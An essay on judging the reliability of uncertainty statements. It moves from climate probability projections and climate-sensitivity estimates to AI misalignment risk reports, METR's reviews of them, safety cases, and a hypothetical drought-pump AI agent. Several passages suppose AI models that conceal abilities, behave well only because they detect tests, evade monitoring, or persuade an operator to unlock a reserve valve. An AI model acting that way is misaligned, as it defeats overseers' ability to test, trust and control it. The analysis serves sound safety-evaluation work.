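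*An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2015) describes how the scientists produced such numbers. They started with a climate model with grid points roughly 300 kilometers apart. Most runs used a simplified version whose ocean was 50 meters deep everywhere and had no currents. Experts picked 31 uncertain settings and a plausible range for each. The team could do only 297 runs, so it used a statistical program called an emulator to estimate what the climate model would have produced with other settings. A regional climate model then added the local detail.

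The team then added a term for the error that no choice of settings would remove:

real climate = result with the best settings + discrepancy

Nobody can measure the discrepancy between a climate model and a future climate. The team estimated it by comparing its model with 12 others, assuming that the real world differs from its model in roughly the way those others do.

Frigg and colleagues object mainly to this assumption. Comparing climate models with one another can't reveal the errors they share, as the UK scientists acknowledged when they called their estimate of the discrepancy a likely lower bound. But Frigg and colleagues worry more that the distribution is in the wrong place than that it is too narrow. They compare the problem to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newton's laws, which get the orbit slightly wrong, so a correction taken from other Newtonian calculations would not help.

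They also doubt that the climate model was close enough to reality for a simple correction to work. An earlier study compared 53 versions of the simplified model with observations of 32 climate variables. Each version's results differed from the observations by an average of between five and eight standard deviations.

Another objection is to the probabilities the team gave the settings before looking at any data. It treated most values in each expert's range as equally plausible, but that assumption isn't neutral, because the resulting probabilities depend on how a setting is expressed. Suppose ice stays in a simulated cloud for between one and five hours. If every duration is equally plausible, there is a 50% chance that it stays for less than three hours. Scientists could just as well describe the process by the rate at which ice falls out, which is proportional to one divided by the duration.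 If every rate between 1/5 and 1 is equally plausible, the chance that the ice stays for less than three hours is 83%. The UK team tried two other starting distributions and found only modest changes in the results, but both distributions were close to the original.

The case for publishing probabilities is mostly practical. People were already building flood barriers, schools and reservoirs that would last for decades. The UK scientists argued that a range of outcomes "would be of limited use" to planners who couldn't tell which outcomes were more likely. A planner without probabilities still has to choose the height of a flood barrier, so she has to rely on her own guess, which may well be worse. The scientists also thought current climate models simulated many aspects of regional climate with considerable skill and included all the major processes likely to matter over the next century,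 though they warned users about the method's limits.

That last argument has some force only if the published numbers are better than her guess. A planner who trusts a precise distribution may not leave room to raise the barrier later, as she might if she knew she was guessing. Frigg and colleagues think planners can make better decisions if they understand the uncertainty, even when nobody can put numbers on it. They seem right about rainfall in a 25-kilometer square in the 2080s, but their objections are weaker for the broad pattern of warming, which they accept is understood well enough to be useful.

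They don't mainly blame the scientists, because the project had defined what it would deliver before anyone had published a workable method for producing it. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if a contract requires a breach rate for the council before anyone knows whether the tests can provide one.

### When a probability is appropriate

Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021) describe two positions in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. They prefer the first, which is that the theory and evidence in climate science basically rule out using probability distributions to express uncertainty about the future climate. The second is that scientists may provide a distribution if it rests on appropriate expert judgment and they recognize the risks of using it.

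A distribution can mislead because its probabilities have to add up to 100%, which leaves no room for ignorance. Suppose the engineer's distribution gives a 10% chance that the river's flow will fall by more than 20%, but she is only 80% sure that the climate models behind it are good enough. If they aren't, she has no idea what the chance is, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall chance is then:

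0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0 to 1) = 8% to 28%

Katzav and colleagues call this kind of statement an imprecise probability and discuss it as one alternative. They prefer to describe what is possible, an approach Katzav has also defended elsewhere. For the council, "8% to 28%" seems more useful than a bare possibility and less misleading than "10%". But the range depends on the engineer's 80%, and she may have little basis for that figure either.

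Whatever form a statement takes, its users need some way to judge how good it is. Baldissera Pacchetti, Dessai and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of state-of-the-art regional climate information*, propose scoring it from 0 to 4 on six questions:

- Can users, including people who aren't experts, see the evidence and the method?
- Does theory support the statement?
- Are the types of evidence independent?
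- How many of the available types did the scientists use?
- Did they explore each type thoroughly?
- Did they compare the results with past observations of the relevant quantity, at the relevant scale?

The questions aren't a simple checklist. When the theory is very strong, the statement needs less variety in its evidence.

Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues applied the scheme to the 2018 projections that succeeded the 2009 set. The new projections again included probabilities for 25-kilometer squares, but they also included 28 separate simulations on a 60-kilometer grid, which showed planners possible futures without assigning a probability to each. The researchers rated the probabilities below the simulations because the method behind the probabilities was less transparent and no theory supported the way it turned model results into estimates of uncertainty.

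The scientists who produced the 2018 projections told users that the probabilities showed how strongly the evidence supported each outcome within the chosen method, but not how confident the scientists were in the strength of that evidence. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues object that this leaves non-experts to work out what the numbers can be used for. An IPCC-style confidence level beside each probability would have helped.

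David Stainforth is an author of all three critiques, so their agreement isn't the same as three independent verdicts.

### Combining three kinds of evidence

Some climate scientists do think they can defend a distribution for climate sensitivity, because several kinds of evidence bear on it. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known one in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They used:

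- what scientists know about individual processes, such as how clouds, water vapor and snow respond to warming
- the historical record of warming, ocean heat and forcing since the 19th century
- ancient climates, especially the last ice age and the warm Pliocene.

For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how probable each kind of evidence would be if that value were the real one. They then multiplied:

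final probability ∝ starting probability × P(processes) × P(historical record) × P(ancient climates)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The calculation gave a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C and a 90% chance that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7°C.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent once the sensitivity is given. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a sensitivity of 3°C and one of 5°C, and each kind of evidence is twice as probable under 3°C. If all three are independent, the odds become eight to one in favor of 3°C, and the chance of 5°C falls to 11%. If two of them share the same errors so completely that they count as one, the odds are four to one and the chance is 20%. If all three overlap that completely, the chance is 33%, so the independence assumption matters most to people who worry about the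 worst case.

Sherwood and colleagues judged the three kinds of evidence to be largely independent. That is reasonable, because an error in a satellite record of clouds has no obvious connection with an error in the chemistry of fossil shells. But scientists use climate models to interpret more than one kind of evidence, including the Pliocene temperatures, so an error that the models share could affect several kinds at once.

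They also tested the starting probabilities more severely than the UK team had. Climate sensitivity is F ÷ L, so treating every value of L as equally plausible is different from treating every sensitivity as equally plausible, as with the ice in the cloud. Basing the starting probabilities on sensitivity instead of feedbacks like L raised the upper end of the 90% range from 4.7 to 5.7°C. Across all their tests, the two-thirds range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C. Publishing these results beside the main estimate shows readers how much the estimate depends on a choice that the data don't settle.

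Sherwood and colleagues' distribution still isn't the only defensible one. Lewis (2022), in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*, changed the statistical method and some of the data, and got a two-thirds range of 1.75 to 2.7°C, which barely overlaps with theirs. The IPCC's 2021 range, which researchers later used to screen out "hot" climate models, is much closer to Sherwood and colleagues' range than to Lewis's.

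The utility's engineer could combine drills, the supervised summer and internal evidence in the same way, but she would first have to check for shared errors. If the same AI grader reads the logs from the drills and the summer, and it misses releases that a supervisor allowed without authority, both sets of logs will look clean because of the grader's error.

### What AI risk reports claim

AI developers have begun to publish their own statements of confidence. In October 2025, Anthropic released a trial report on the risk from misalignment, meaning that an AI model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

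Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to mid-July. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that the list of threats is complete enough. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, the conclusion was that the risk was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

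The third claim shows how the argument works. It holds that severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct everywhere, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

| Source of the argument | How unlikely it makes unknown severe misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
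| The training that produced the new models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the new models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four arguments is strong enough to establish "very unlikely" alone. Combining them resembles Sherwood and colleagues' calculation, though this comparison is an inference, and the result depends just as much on the arguments being independent. If earlier and new models both detected the tests and behaved well because of it, two of the four arguments would fail together. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

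METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good conduct. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

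Those criticisms help explain why capability mattered so much. If the evidence can't rule out bad aims, and the monitoring might miss bad actions, the best remaining reason for reassurance is that the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe if they tried. This argument is reasonable for the models that existed in July, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

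In the IPCC's terms, Anthropic had stated a likelihood, and METR's reviewers accepted it but attached low confidence to it. The reviewers didn't use those terms, but the terms would make their position clearer. Reporting only that METR agreed would leave out most of what it found.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

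METR has separated conclusions from arguments in other reviews too. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this rating. After the August report, METR had much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

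Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying such reports is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step toward the structure she wants, but two experts can still read "somewhat unlikely" differently, and outsiders can't check undisclosed evidence.

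### Safety cases and declared assumptions

Engineers in fields such as rail, nuclear power and military aviation use a more formal document called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument divides one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or an explicit assumption. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that fails.

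*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make about advanced AI into four kinds: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. METR's agreement with Anthropic relied mostly on the first kind.

A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that they had treated it as a paperwork exercise. They assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and relied on that record instead of examining the parts that could fail.

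*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a partial remedy, in which regulators require developers to identify the main assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. A developer might assume, for example, that it has thought of every serious threat, that its test tasks are a good substitute for real ones, and that its testers have brought out the AI model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to halt development if an evaluation shows unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions.

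Halting development is a severe penalty for a gap that every developer has, and it would give developers a strong incentive to write weak justifications. The duty to declare assumptions is easier to defend, and Anthropic's August report shows why it matters. According to the same commentary, Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a developer states that its rating depends on a working filter, somebody has a reason to check the filter.

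For the utility, refusing an unjustified claim costs much less than halting AI development would, because people already know how to run the pumps.

### A claim the utility's engineer could defend

Suppose the agent broke the low-pressure rule on two of the 1,000 simulated drought days and never used the firefighting reserve without approval. The engineer could then write something like this:

| Part | What she writes |
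|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can run the pumps in a severe drought as long as a physical lock keeps the reserve valve shut. It will likely break the low-pressure rule on fewer than 1 day in 100 (medium confidence). |
| Scope | The exact agent tested; inflow no more than 30% below the lowest on record; up to 120 days; an operator always on duty |
| Evidence | The 1,000 simulated days, and accurate forecasts of low-pressure breaches in one dry summer |
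| Assumptions | The simulated pipes behave like the real ones at very low flow. The graders miss few breaches. The agent manages pressure in the same way whether or not it suspects a test. |
| Untested conditions | A large fire during the drought; a failed phone network; a neighboring city's agent drawing on the same river |
| Not claimed | Any rate of unapproved use of the reserve if the lock were removed |
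| Grounds for withdrawal | Any change to the agent; inflow below the tested range; any attempt to use the reserve without a recorded "yes"; low pressure on two of the first 30 drought days |

The two rules need different kinds of statement because the evidence for them differs. For pressure, there were two breaches in 1,000 independent simulated days, so we can be 95% confident that the simulator's breach rate is below about 0.63%. The 1% limit leaves a little room for error in the simulator. If real droughts produced twice as many breaches as simulated ones, the upper bound would be about 1.3%, which is over the limit, so she writes "likely" rather than "very likely". Her confidence is medium because physics and a summer's record support the simulation of the pipes, but neither covers a flow this low.

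For the reserve, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.3% in the simulator. She doesn't give the council this figure, because the agent may have recognized the drills and no simulated hospital puts quite the same pressure on it as a real one. She can say only that nobody can rule out an unapproved release. The lock lets the council act without knowing how likely one would be. It turns that part of the case into an argument from inability. Unlike the argument METR relied on, it doesn't fail just because the next AI model is more capable. It could still fail if the agent persuades a tired operator to unlock the valve, so she should test the operators as well.

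The grounds for withdrawal have to be events that someone will notice in time. An agent that breaks the pressure rule on 1 day in 100 has only about a 4% chance of breaking it on two or more of the first 30 days, if the days are independent. The days may not be independent, because one burst pipe can cause low pressure two days in a row. If the rule is broken on two days, the engineer should therefore look for the cause, and people should run the pumps while she does.

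A council member who thinks this is too long for a simple question can find the answer in the first row. The other rows give the conditions under which that answer stops applying. The promise to withdraw may be the most expensive part, because the utility has to keep enough operators trained to take over the whole network in the middle of a drought, including those who haven't run it by hand since the agent arrived.
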